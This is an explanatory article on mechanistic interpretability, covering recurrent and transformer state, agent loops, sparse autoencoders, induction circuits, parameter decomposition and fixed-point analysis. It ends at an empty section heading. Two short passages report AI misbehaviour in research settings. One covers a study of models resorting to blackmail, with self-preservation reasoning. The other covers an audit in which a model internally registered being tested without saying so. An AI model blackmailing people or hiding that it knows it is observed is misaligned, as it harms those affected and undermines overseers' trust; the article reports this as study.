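# Decomposing learned neural networks to explain behaviour that unfolds over many steps

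## Networks that act over many steps, and what it means to decompose them

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, come from training on examples. Nobody writes down how the network does its task, so researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work it out afterwards. They study the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output. Their usual strategy is decomposition, which means splitting the network into parts, studying each part separately, and then recombining the parts to explain the whole.

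Most of the field's successful explanations concern a single output, such as the next word after a short prompt. But much of what people now use networks for takes many steps. A recurrent network may have to hold a number in memory for hundreds of steps, a chatbot may be on the fiftieth turn of a conversation, and an agent (a language model connected to software that carries out the actions it chooses) may click through a website for several minutes. Researchers have not settled whether decomposition can explain behaviour of this length, and part of their disagreement is about what there is to explain.

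### A task that fails at the seventh action

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, ran a language model as a web agent, with at most ten interactions per task and a list of the available actions beside each page. One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the site of CarMax, a used-car dealer. The model tried to type into a search box, although this was not a listed action. Clicking a "Shop" link would have worked. Suppose, for illustration, that this happened at the seventh action, after six that looked sensible.

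One explanation would cover only the network's computation at the seventh action and trace how the text of that page led it to output the name of a search box. Another would follow the run from the beginning, and might find that the agent adopted a search strategy at the second action and kept it. A third would include the website, since the same choice would have been fine on a page with a search box. All three could be true at once, but they suggest different repairs, and a researcher who has found one would still have to look for the others.

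*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. By that standard, a good explanation of the failed run should predict whether a different page, a different second action or an altered activation would have prevented the failure.

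Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that the unit of explanation for agents is the trajectory, the full sequence of states, actions and observations, because success or failure is a property of the whole sequence rather than of any one decision. They distinguish agents from static models by how people judge the behaviour rather than by architecture, so a network that loops internally a thousand times is still static if only its final answer matters.

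### The state of a recurrent network and of a transformer

The state of a system is everything about it now that affects what it does next. In a recurrent network the state is a list of numbers of fixed length, h(t), and the network updates it by a single rule:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

Here x(t) is the input at step t, and F is the function the network has learned, which is the same at every step. If the list has 200 entries at the first step, it still has 200 at the ten-thousandth, so whatever the network retains of its past has to fit into them.

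Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, process a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and an operation called attention lets each position use information from all the earlier ones. To write text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, a sampling routine picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the extended sequence becomes the next input. So the state is the sequence itself, which grows by one token per step.

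Transformers and recurrent networks are more similar than they look. For each token, every layer of a transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for later positions to use; together these form the key-value cache. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, showed that a transformer can be written as a recurrent network whose state at step t is a table with g(t) rows. Setting g(t) = 1 gives an ordinary recurrent network, g(t) = t gives a transformer, and g(t) = min(t, k) gives a transformer whose memory stops growing at k entries. Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *Bottlenecked Transformers*, likewise describe text generation as an update of the cache followed by a random draw of the next token. They point out that a recurrent network has to recompress its past at every step, while a transformer's cache keeps a detailed record of the past,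 including much that doesn't help predict what comes next.

Oren and colleagues tested how much of that record models rely on by capping the cache of several models of about 7 billion parameters. Whenever the cache was full, they dropped the entry that received the least attention. The models predicted the text of full-length books almost as well with one eighth of their 4,096 entries as with all of them, but needed about half to answer questions about scientific papers. The state that matters is therefore smaller than the full cache, by a factor that depends on the task. These models are small and their contexts short by present standards, so the exact fractions probably do not carry over to larger models with longer contexts.

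### Layers, tokens and turns

"Step" can mean a layer, a token or a turn, and arguments about long behaviour often go wrong by sliding between them.

| Kind of step | What changes | Weights | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | The activations at each position | Different at every layer | Fixed by the design, from 6 to about 100 |
| Token | The sequence gains one token | The same every time | Open-ended, often thousands |
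| Turn or action | The context takes in a whole message or action, and the response to it | The same every time | Ten at most in the web task |

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the passage from one layer to the next as x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f_ℓ(x(ℓ)). The subscript on f matters, because it means that each layer applies a different function. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call this path through the layers the vertical trajectory, and the path from one generated token to the next the horizontal one. Along the horizontal path the entire stack of layers runs again with the same weights. A turn or an action contains many such runs, and then something outside the network, a user or a website, replies. (Training is one more process in time, and the only one in which the weights move. They stay frozen during a conversation or a web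 task.)

The classical mathematics of dynamical systems works best when one rule acts repeatedly on a state of fixed size. Layers are a poor fit because the rule changes at each layer and the process ends after a few dozen steps. Generating tokens reuses the same rule, but the state grows with each token, so, as Farid notes, a context never returns to an earlier state. A model stuck repeating one sentence is in a loop only if one considers just the last few lines. This limits how the term "attractor" can apply, since an attractor is a state or set of states toward which nearby trajectories move and where they stay. Jaca and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the context as a fixed-length window that discards its oldest entry whenever a new one arrives. This keeps the state bounded, but the description does not quite fit a model that discards nothing.

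Random sampling also makes behaviour over many steps harder to explain, because a single transcript is only one of many that the model could have produced from the same prompt. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied this in models that write out their reasoning before answering. They kept the text up to a chosen sentence, regenerated the rest 100 times, and compared the outcomes. Removing a sentence once was often not enough, because the model wrote the same idea again later, so they also counted how many interventions it took before the idea stopped reappearing.

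One test case was a scenario in which models resort to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four interventions, and their absence hardly changed how often the model blackmailed. Sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. Someone reading only one transcript might easily have picked the self-preservation sentence as the cause, since it reads like a motive.

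### The agent loop

For an agent, the cycle of acting and receiving a response comes down to four equations, which follow Aghzal and colleagues with one letter changed:

- Perception: x(t) = enc(o(t)). Software turns the raw observation o(t), here a web page, into tokens.
- Memory: m(t) = u(m(t−1), x(t)). A rule u decides what the agent carries forward.
- Choice of action: a(t) = π(m(t), x(t)). The language model π produces the next action.
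- Environment: E(t+1) = f_env(E(t), a(t)). The website changes in response, and its new condition yields the next observation o(t+1).

The symbol π covers all the layer and token steps of one decision, and interpretability tools apply to it. The update rule u is ordinary code that an engineer wrote, and f_env belongs to whoever runs the website.

The web agent shows how much can depend on the last two. Its prompt contains the task, the current page, the available actions and up to three previous steps. By the seventh action, the prompt no longer includes the second, but the second can still affect the seventh because it helped determine which page the agent is now on. Part of the system's memory is therefore in the website. The full state of the loop is the pair m(t) and E(t), so recording only the network's activations leaves out E(t).

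### What the tools do

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as a cycle of three stages. Researchers split the network into components, form hypotheses about what each component does, and test those hypotheses, returning to an earlier stage when a test fails. Splitting the network is hard because the obvious components, individual neurons and attention heads (the separate units that perform attention within a layer), often respond to several unrelated things.

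Many researchers therefore work with features, which are directions in a network's activations that stand for recognisable concepts. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition of a feature. A circuit is a connected set of components that together carry out a recognisable computation, such as copying an earlier word.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations, such as whether the current sentence is in French. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but doesn't show whether the network uses it.

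Steering tests whether a network uses a particular direction in its activations. The researcher adds the direction to the activations and watches whether the behaviour changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a common way to find the direction by recording the activations on positive text and on negative text and subtracting one from the other.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another to find out what it causes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the second while overwriting one activation with its saved counterpart. If the output shifts from Rome toward Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. The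 method works because the prompts differ only in the landmark, and the result covers only that difference.

An agent's run rarely contains such pairs. Each action changes the page, the history and the list of options together, so, as Aghzal and colleagues argue, no two steps share a comparable baseline. Probes and steering directions have a milder version of this problem, because they are derived from activations collected in particular contexts, and a long run keeps producing contexts outside that sample.

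Two functions might activate different neurons and still depend on shared machinery. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) therefore tests for separateness by switching off one candidate part (ablation) and checking whether it was doing separate work. This is a sound test for the task at hand, but it does not establish how separate the parts remain when a small interaction between them can build up over a hundred steps.

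### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, addressed this question in "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room reach about the same temperature after several hours, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is almost the same throughout the building.

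Suppose a table lists the rate of heat flow between every pair of cubicles, with cubicles of the same room side by side. The large numbers then fall into square blocks along the diagonal, one per room, and every number outside the blocks is at most a small number ε. Simon concluded that in the short run, each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, a part depends on the others only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough.

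The second conclusion is easy to forget, and a smaller example shows what it costs to forget it. Let two units hold the values a and b, and let each pass 1% of its value to the other at every step:

a(t+1) = 0.99 a(t) + 0.01 b(t)

b(t+1) = 0.01 a(t) + 0.99 b(t)

Weak coupling that has little effect in one step can dominate over many steps. If the units start at (1, 0), a prediction that ignores the exchange stays at (1, 0) forever. After one step the true values are (0.99, 0.01), so the prediction is off by 0.01, which most experimenters would attribute to noise. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap between the units is multiplied by 0.98 at each step. After 100 steps the gap is 0.98 to the power 100, or about 0.13, and since the total stays at 1, the values are about (0.57, 0.43). The prediction is now off by about 0.43, and the error is still growing toward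 its limit of 0.5.

The error here came from leaving out the 1% link when recombining the two units, not from splitting the system. With the link restored, the prediction is exact at any length. Showing that two parts of a network look independent on single outputs is therefore not enough. Researchers also have to measure the weak links between the parts and include them at every step of the run.

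Two things make that harder in a network than in a building. First, the insulation in Simon's walls never changes, but attention recalculates how strongly tokens affect one another in every new context, so a link that measures 1% on one prompt may be much stronger on the next. Second, heat flow evens out differences, which is why the error above can never exceed 0.5, but a nonlinear system can magnify them. An error of 0.01 that grows by 5% per step exceeds 1.3 after 100 steps.

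Simon wrote that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems, though common in nature. He left open whether the world really has this structure or whether people mainly notice the parts of it that do. The same doubt applies to a trained network, where the circuits researchers have described may simply be the ones that were easiest to separate.

Researchers can accept all of this and still explain the failed seventh action differently. On the parts account, the explanation is a fixed set of learned parts and a record of which were active at each step. On the dynamical account, it is how the network's state moves, settles and branches during the run. On the situated account, the thing to explain is the network and the website together, because neither produces the run alone.

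## The case for splitting the network into parts

The parts account starts from the fact that the network's weights are frozen. A chatbot uses the same weights on its fiftieth turn as on its first, so a finite set of learned parts must produce every step, and the context only changes which parts are active.

In this general form, the argument holds for any frozen network and is close to trivial. If a network used all of its weights at every step, a record of the active parts would be as complicated as the network itself. The account is informative only if two empirical claims are true, that few parts matter at any one step and that each part does the same job whenever it is active.

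Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a strong form of the first claim. In *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he argues that every model is really a sparse mixture of experts, meaning that only a small sub-network matters each time the model runs. On this view, interpretability methods are competing proposals for finding those sub-networks. His example is a question about whether someone who has had four drinks should drive home because everyone else has had eight. Models consistently answer yes, and a Goodfire researcher traced the answer to a single neuron.

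### Features and the sparse autoencoder

Most of the field stopped treating single neurons as the parts of a network years ago because of their mixed responses, which researchers call polysemanticity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues describe one hypothesised cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that involves many neurons. For instance, two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart and only one concept is usually present at a time. Each neuron would then respond to more than one concept.

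A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to recover such directions. It takes an activation vector x, computes a longer list f of feature strengths, and rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, normally with length 1. Training minimises

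‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which puts a price on every active feature. Suppose x has length 2 along one feature's direction and λ is 0.1. Leaving the feature off costs 4 in error, while setting it to 2 costs only 0.2 in penalty. (The cheapest value is in fact 1.95, so the penalty makes features look slightly weaker than they are.)

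The same penalty can also create parts that the network doesn't have. Suppose the network represents a black cat with two features at right angles, "black" and "cat", each with strength 1. Using both gives a penalty of 2λ. A single "black cat" feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same vector at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.4λ. So an SAE with spare room in its dictionary lowers its penalty by replacing general features with narrow ones, a problem known as feature splitting.

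In October 2023, Anthropic researchers used an SAE to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, an early success listed in the company's series of online articles, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Early enthusiasm for SAEs later faded. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, by 2024–2025 different teams were getting different features from the same model, and a feature that had seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Common summary scores don't reliably catch these problems, because SAEs can also score well when trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

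The objective also sums a separate loss for each token, so it ignores the order of the tokens. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include preliminary work on SAEs that average over whole turns of a conversation.

### Induction, a circuit that spans positions

A feature describes what is present at one position. Explaining behaviour over a sequence in terms of parts also requires circuits that connect positions. The best-understood example is induction, in which the model predicts "B" after seeing "A B" and later "A" again.

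Suppose "Vera" is token 10, "Lindqvist" is token 11, and "Vera" comes back at token 400. Two attention heads in different layers do the work:

1. At token 11, a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and copies its identity. The activations at token 11 now carry both "Lindqvist" and "the previous token was Vera".
2. A head in a later layer uses the second piece of information to compute token 11's key, the vector against which later positions are matched.
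3. At token 400, the same later head computes a query that matches the keys of tokens that came right after "Vera". Token 11 is the best match.
4. The head copies "Lindqvist" from token 11 to token 400, which makes it the likely next token.

In 2022, Anthropic researchers argued in *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads may be the main mechanism by which language models learn from their context. Their evidence was strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mostly correlational for larger models.

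Induction suits the parts account very well. The two heads' weights implement a general rule for matching and copying, which could work over 39 tokens or 389. They contain nothing about Vera; the key-value cache supplies those details. But a list of active parts is not enough. The next word, "Lindqvist", can't be predicted just from knowing that the induction head was active at token 400, so the record also has to include what information the head moved and from where.

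### Attribution graphs and the planned rhyme

Finding circuits by hand is slow, and attribution graphs automate part of it. Researchers first train transcoders, which resemble SAEs but use sparse features to approximate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its input. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used transcoders with 49,152 features per layer, or 589,824 across the model's 12 layers. Researchers then draw a graph for a single prompt, with a node for each active feature at each token position and an edge for each direct contribution of one feature to another. If a feature has strength 2 and each unit adds 0.3 to a later feature's input, the edge has weight 0.6. Finally, they remove the nodes that contributed little to the output.

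Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models of the time, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

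To test whether those features affected the next line or were merely associated with "grab it", the researchers intervened on them. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote one ending in "green". The earlier words of the line also changed to lead up to the new ending. Emmanuel Ameisen, of the same team, says in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that models often determine several tokens in advance what they will write.

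This is good evidence that parts active at one step can control a word several steps later, and also the words in between, though the distance was less than a dozen tokens. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show that a head moved information from one position to another but not why it attended there. In the induction example, such a graph would show "Lindqvist" passing from token 11 to token 400 but omit the more interesting matching step. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

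### Decomposing the weights

SAEs and transcoders split activations, which are the results of a computation. Parameter decomposition splits the weights that do the computing. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, point out that a transcoder is a different kind of network from the one it imitates, so it may get the same answer in another way. Their parameter components, by contrast, have to meet four conditions:

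- Together they add up to the original weights.
- As few as possible are needed on any one input.
- The needed ones are enough on that input, whichever of the others researchers remove, wholly or partly, and in whatever combination.
- Each one is as simple as possible.

The method developed in three stages. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from early 2025, represented each component with as many numbers as the network has weights, so a thousand components needed as much memory as a thousand copies of the network. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), later that year, used much smaller components. Both were applied mainly to toy models. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), published in May 2026, is the first version to cover a full language model, though a small one with 67 million parameters and four layers.

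SPD and VPD write each weight matrix W as a sum of subcomponents:

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Given an input x, subcomponent c contributes (V_c · x) U_c. The dot product measures how much of x lies along V_c, and the subcomponent outputs that amount along U_c, so it has no effect when x is orthogonal to V_c. Δ is whatever the subcomponents don't capture. Including it makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. Researchers can then cluster subcomponents from different matrices into full components, though Bushnaq and colleagues found that most subcomponents were interpretable without this step.

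A separate network, trained alongside, predicts how important each subcomponent is at each token position. The importance g runs from 0 (removable) to 1 (indispensable). At every position, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a number m between g and 1, runs the altered network, and compares its output probabilities with the original's. A subcomponent with g = 1 is left unchanged, while one with g = 0 can be scaled down by any amount or removed entirely. Training pushes the importances down and penalises any change in the output. The result is a table with a row for each token and a column for each subcomponent, which is the kind of record that an explanation in terms of parts requires.

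Requiring that subcomponents be removable in any combination is stricter than requiring only that they be removable all at once. Suppose subcomponent A adds 3 to a word's score and B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would count as unimportant under the weaker requirement. Removing only one changes the score by 3, so both count as important under the stricter one.

SPD chose its values of m at random, which tends to miss the most damaging combinations. If 10,000 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each move a word's score by 0.001, half up and half down, removing a random half typically shifts the score by about 0.05, because most of the effects cancel. Removing all the ones that push upward shifts it by 5. VPD therefore also uses adversarial ablation, in which an optimiser adjusts the values of m to do as much damage as possible. Herbert Simon's weak links cause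 the same problem over time, but here the small effects add up across parts within a single step.

VPD's other main addition is a penalty on subcomponents that are needed on many inputs. The penalty favours separating mechanisms that one subcomponent would otherwise combine.

### What the decomposition found

VPD split the small model's 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 subcomponents that were used, of which an average of 205, or 2.1%, mattered at any one token position. This supports the claim that few parts matter at each step. Giving VPD up to four times as much capacity did not increase the number of subcomponents it used, whereas the transcoders trained for comparison used more features when given larger dictionaries. VPD also reproduced the model's behaviour with fewer active parts than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues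 trained both with the same objective.

The reconstruction is far from exact. Randomly ablating the unneeded parts raises the prediction loss from the original model's 2.71 to 2.84, a level the model had reached after 27% of its training. Multiplying every subcomponent by its importance instead raises the loss to 2.99.

Adversarial ablation does much more damage. After 20 steps of optimisation, the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the ablated model's is 0.83, where zero means identical predictions. After 160 steps it is 25. A model that spread its probability evenly over its vocabulary would score below 11, so by then the ablated model is confidently wrong. Some "unneeded" subcomponents evidently matter in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should survive every attack, since an optimiser can exploit random noise in unused weights. But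 they say they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

One of their case studies shows what adversarial ablation adds. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Without adversarial ablation, the search for the responsible subcomponents returned just six. These suggested a simple explanation, in which one pathway carried femaleness from "princess" and another used "lost" to predict a pronoun. With only those six active, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. But when the adversarial optimiser selected which of the other subcomponents stayed active, the probability fell below 0.0005.

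A search that included adversarial ablation returned 150 subcomponents, with which the probability under attack fell only to 0.443. So the small circuit was enough to produce the answer but left out most of what the network was doing, including whatever suppresses rival predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much of the earlier work on circuits has this flaw.

They also tried to control the model by rewriting one subcomponent so that every emoticon the model produced would be a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, and they describe the case as cherry-picked.

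### Attention layers

The results on attention are the most directly relevant to behaviour that unfolds over many steps, because only attention moves information between positions in a transformer. Earlier researchers mostly treated the attention head as the unit of analysis, but the subcomponents found with VPD usually span several heads.

In the model's second layer, for example, one subcomponent of the query matrix is important on 96.7% of tokens, and one of the key matrix on 99.8%. They match most strongly at short distances, and removing the query subcomponent sharply reduces attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. At least in this model, the "previous-token head" that does the first step of induction may therefore be a computation that several heads share.

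Another query subcomponent in the same layer responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but its importance is usually high only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. When the verb follows "she", the subcomponent still responds strongly but hardly matters. A query can affect the output only if some earlier token has a matching key, as "it" and "there" do. How much an active subcomponent matters can therefore depend on a token much earlier in the text. A verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence, and a longer context would presumably contain more of these false matches.

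The decomposition also showed attention layers working in series, as they do in induction. When the text contains an opening angle bracket and then "u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket with probability 0.547. The second layer carries information about the opening bracket forward to "v". In the third layer, this information contributes to a query that matches opening brackets, and the match brings over more detail about the bracket's type. Removing the second layer's attention output at "v" cut the probability to 0.015.

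### Neurons again, and a change of priorities

Several groups have found that single neurons make better parts than most researchers had thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in a transformer's MLP blocks, the non-attention portion of each layer, give descriptions as sparse as SAE features do. On a standard test of whether verbs agree with their subjects, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

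In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went further, in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A well-known neuron in an early image model responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and for years this served as a textbook case of arbitrary mixing. Cammarata argues that both contain a pointed, V-shaped contour, and that the neuron detects this shape. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes his preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B: about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. (A neuron has two poles, because its positive and negative activations count separately.)

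In 2023 Cammarata managed to interpret only 1.7% of neurons, but that was in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and Mowshowitz warns against comparing the two percentages. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a new figure for GPT-2 XL of about 70%, from a random sample of 500 neurons. Anthropic researchers separately reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

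IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. Nanda also doubts that knowing what a neuron mostly does can ever guarantee a complete picture. This second objection seems more serious for long runs. If a neuron has one main job and some minor ones, the main job may well explain most single outputs, but Simon's argument gives reason to worry about small contributions that repeat at every step. Even so, these findings make it more plausible that a part does the same job whenever it is active.

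Anthropic's interpretability team has nonetheless changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team's main goal had long been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but that over the past year it had moved toward work likely to help safety within about 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, but most of the reasons he gives are practical. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text catches less, and investigators need to know quickly why a particular model misbehaved. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

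Some newer tools don't split the network into parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training still rewards accurate reconstruction, as it does for an SAE, but the activation is represented by a passage of text instead of a list of features. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model represented internally that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this.

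The change of priorities is weak evidence against the parts account. It suggests that two of the most experienced teams no longer expect a full decomposition soon enough to be useful, but one may still be possible.

### Parameter decomposition beyond 512 tokens

What parameter decomposition has shown about long sequences is limited. The decomposed model has a context of 512 tokens, and Bushnaq and colleagues traced circuits from input to output only on prompts of five or six. Even there, they followed a few main pathways and did not try to understand the whole graph. They did not study a conversation or an agent. (Aghzal and colleagues did try to find circuits in their web agent, without success.)

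The method aims to make it possible to remove unneeded subcomponents in any combination without changing the output, and explanations of long runs need this property. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains the output at token 100 and another explains the output at token 200. If the property holds, a network containing only these two sets will still produce both outputs, so explanations of single steps can together explain the run. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this.

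Small errors at each token also compound. The increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.84 per token adds up to 13 over 100 tokens, so the ablated network typically gives a passage of that length a probability about 440,000 times lower than the original does. It may still write sensible text, and the samples that Bushnaq and colleagues inspected mostly resembled the original model's. But its text would soon differ from the original's, so it cannot yet be used in place of the original to explain why a particular run went the way it did.

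The clustering step groups subcomponents that tend to be important at the same token position, so it might never group the two halves of a mechanism that spans positions. In induction, for example, the key can belong to token 11 and the query to token 400. Earlier researchers recovered induction heads with SPD in a toy transformer trained for that task. But nobody has yet shown that the method can assemble such a mechanism from a language model's subcomponents without a person specifying in advance what to look for.

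Even a perfect decomposition would leave a lot to read. At 205 important subcomponents per token, the record for a single 512-token window has about 105,000 entries, and an agent's run can be many times longer. To explain the behaviour, someone would still have to find a pattern in how the active parts follow one another over time.

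## The case for describing the network as a dynamical system

Researchers who describe the network as a dynamical system study how its whole state changes over time before they study its parts. They treat the state as a point in a space with one axis per unit, so a run becomes a path through that space. The network's long-run behaviour then depends on where these paths settle, which differences between them last, and where they branch. A path can be simple even when no single unit is. For example, two hundred units may each respond to a mix of things while the state as a whole moves along one line.

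The approach comes largely from neuroscience. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) compare the search for circuits to an older search for "grandmother cells", neurons that each stand for one specific concept. They argue that neuroscientists have since made progress by treating the activity of many neurons as a single state that changes over time. Before a movement, for example, activity in the motor system seems to bring a population of neurons into a suitable starting state.

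### Fixed points and attractors

For a given input x, a fixed point is a state h* that the update rule F leaves unchanged, so F(h*, x) = h*. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (Ceni, Ashwin and Livi, 2019) classifies fixed points by how paths behave near them. A stable fixed point is the simplest kind of attractor, and every path that starts close enough converges to it. A repeller drives nearby paths away in every direction, while a saddle attracts them in some directions and repels them in others.

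One unit is enough to turn this into a memory. As an illustration, let the state be a single number with the rule

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + x(t))

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Without input, this network has fixed points at 0 and at about 0.96 and −0.96. From 0.1 the state goes to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85 and settles at 0.96, and from −0.1 it settles at −0.96. The two outer points are attractors, and the paths branch at zero. The network can therefore store one bit. If it is resting at −0.96, an input of 1 moves it only to −0.72, from where it falls back. An input of 3 moves it to 0.80, and it then settles at 0.96.

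A line attractor is a continuous line of fixed points. If something pushes the network's state off the line, the state returns to the line, but if something pushes it along the line, it stays where it ends up. A line attractor can therefore hold any value within a range, whereas separate attractors can only hold one of a limited number of values.

### Finding fixed points in a trained network

In a network with hundreds of units, nobody can find these states by inspection. Running the network forward leads only to attractors, so it misses the saddles. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a method that finds all of these kinds. They wrote it for continuous time, and for a network that moves in steps it goes as follows:

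1. Choose an input x, usually zero, and hold it constant. Run the network on its task and save many of the states it passes through.
2. From each saved state, let an optimiser adjust h to minimise q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖². The difference F(h, x) − h is the move the state would make in one step, so q is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else.
3. Keep the states at which q falls below a small threshold.
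4. Around each such state h*, approximate the network by a linear rule, under which a small displacement δ from h* becomes Jδ one step later. J is the Jacobian, the matrix of local rates of change. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in unit i's next value per unit of change in unit j.
5. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of J. An eigenvector is a direction in which J only stretches or shrinks a displacement, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so.

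After k steps, a displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is λᵏ times its original size. Researchers usually convert this into a memory length, τ = 1/|ln|λ||, the number of steps after which about 37% of the displacement remains.

| Eigenvalue | Memory τ, in steps | Left after 10 steps | Left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1% | Practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 90% | 37% |
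| 0.999 | 999.5 | 99% | 90% |
| 1 | Unlimited | 100% | 100% |
| 1.05 | None, the displacement grows | 163% | About 13,000% |

A fixed point is stable if all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size, and a saddle has a few that are larger. On a perfect line attractor, the eigenvalue along the line is exactly 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and mean that the state spirals.

The memory length τ measures how long a network retains a graded value, but it is a poor guide to how long the network can stay in one of several separate attractors. In the one-unit network, the eigenvalue at the fixed point 0.96 is about 0.17, which gives a memory of roughly half a step, yet the network holds its bit for as long as it runs. The bit is safe because small disturbances die out quickly and the state returns to the fixed point.

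Sussillo and Barak tested the method on a network of 1,000 units that had to remember three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to show the sign of the latest pulse. Starting from 600 saved states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits, and most of the rest were saddles with a single unstable direction. To check that the network used these saddles, Sussillo and Barak gradually raised the size of one pulse from 0 to 1. The state passed closer to a saddle as the pulse grew, and then crossed to a different attractor. Nobody had designed this arrangement of fixed points, since training specified only the correct outputs.

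True fixed points are not always necessary. A second network, of 100 units, had to report the average of the last two pulses, so it had to store two numbers. It stored them on a plane of slow points, where q is small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak had to run the network for 1,000 seconds to map the drift across this plane, while a normal trial took about 30 seconds, so the points were effectively fixed for the task. Researchers must therefore judge how small q needs to be. Sussillo and Barak accepted slow points with q up to 10⁻⁴, whereas *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), which uses the same search, requires q below 10⁻¹⁰ for a fixed point.

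### Adding up the words of a review

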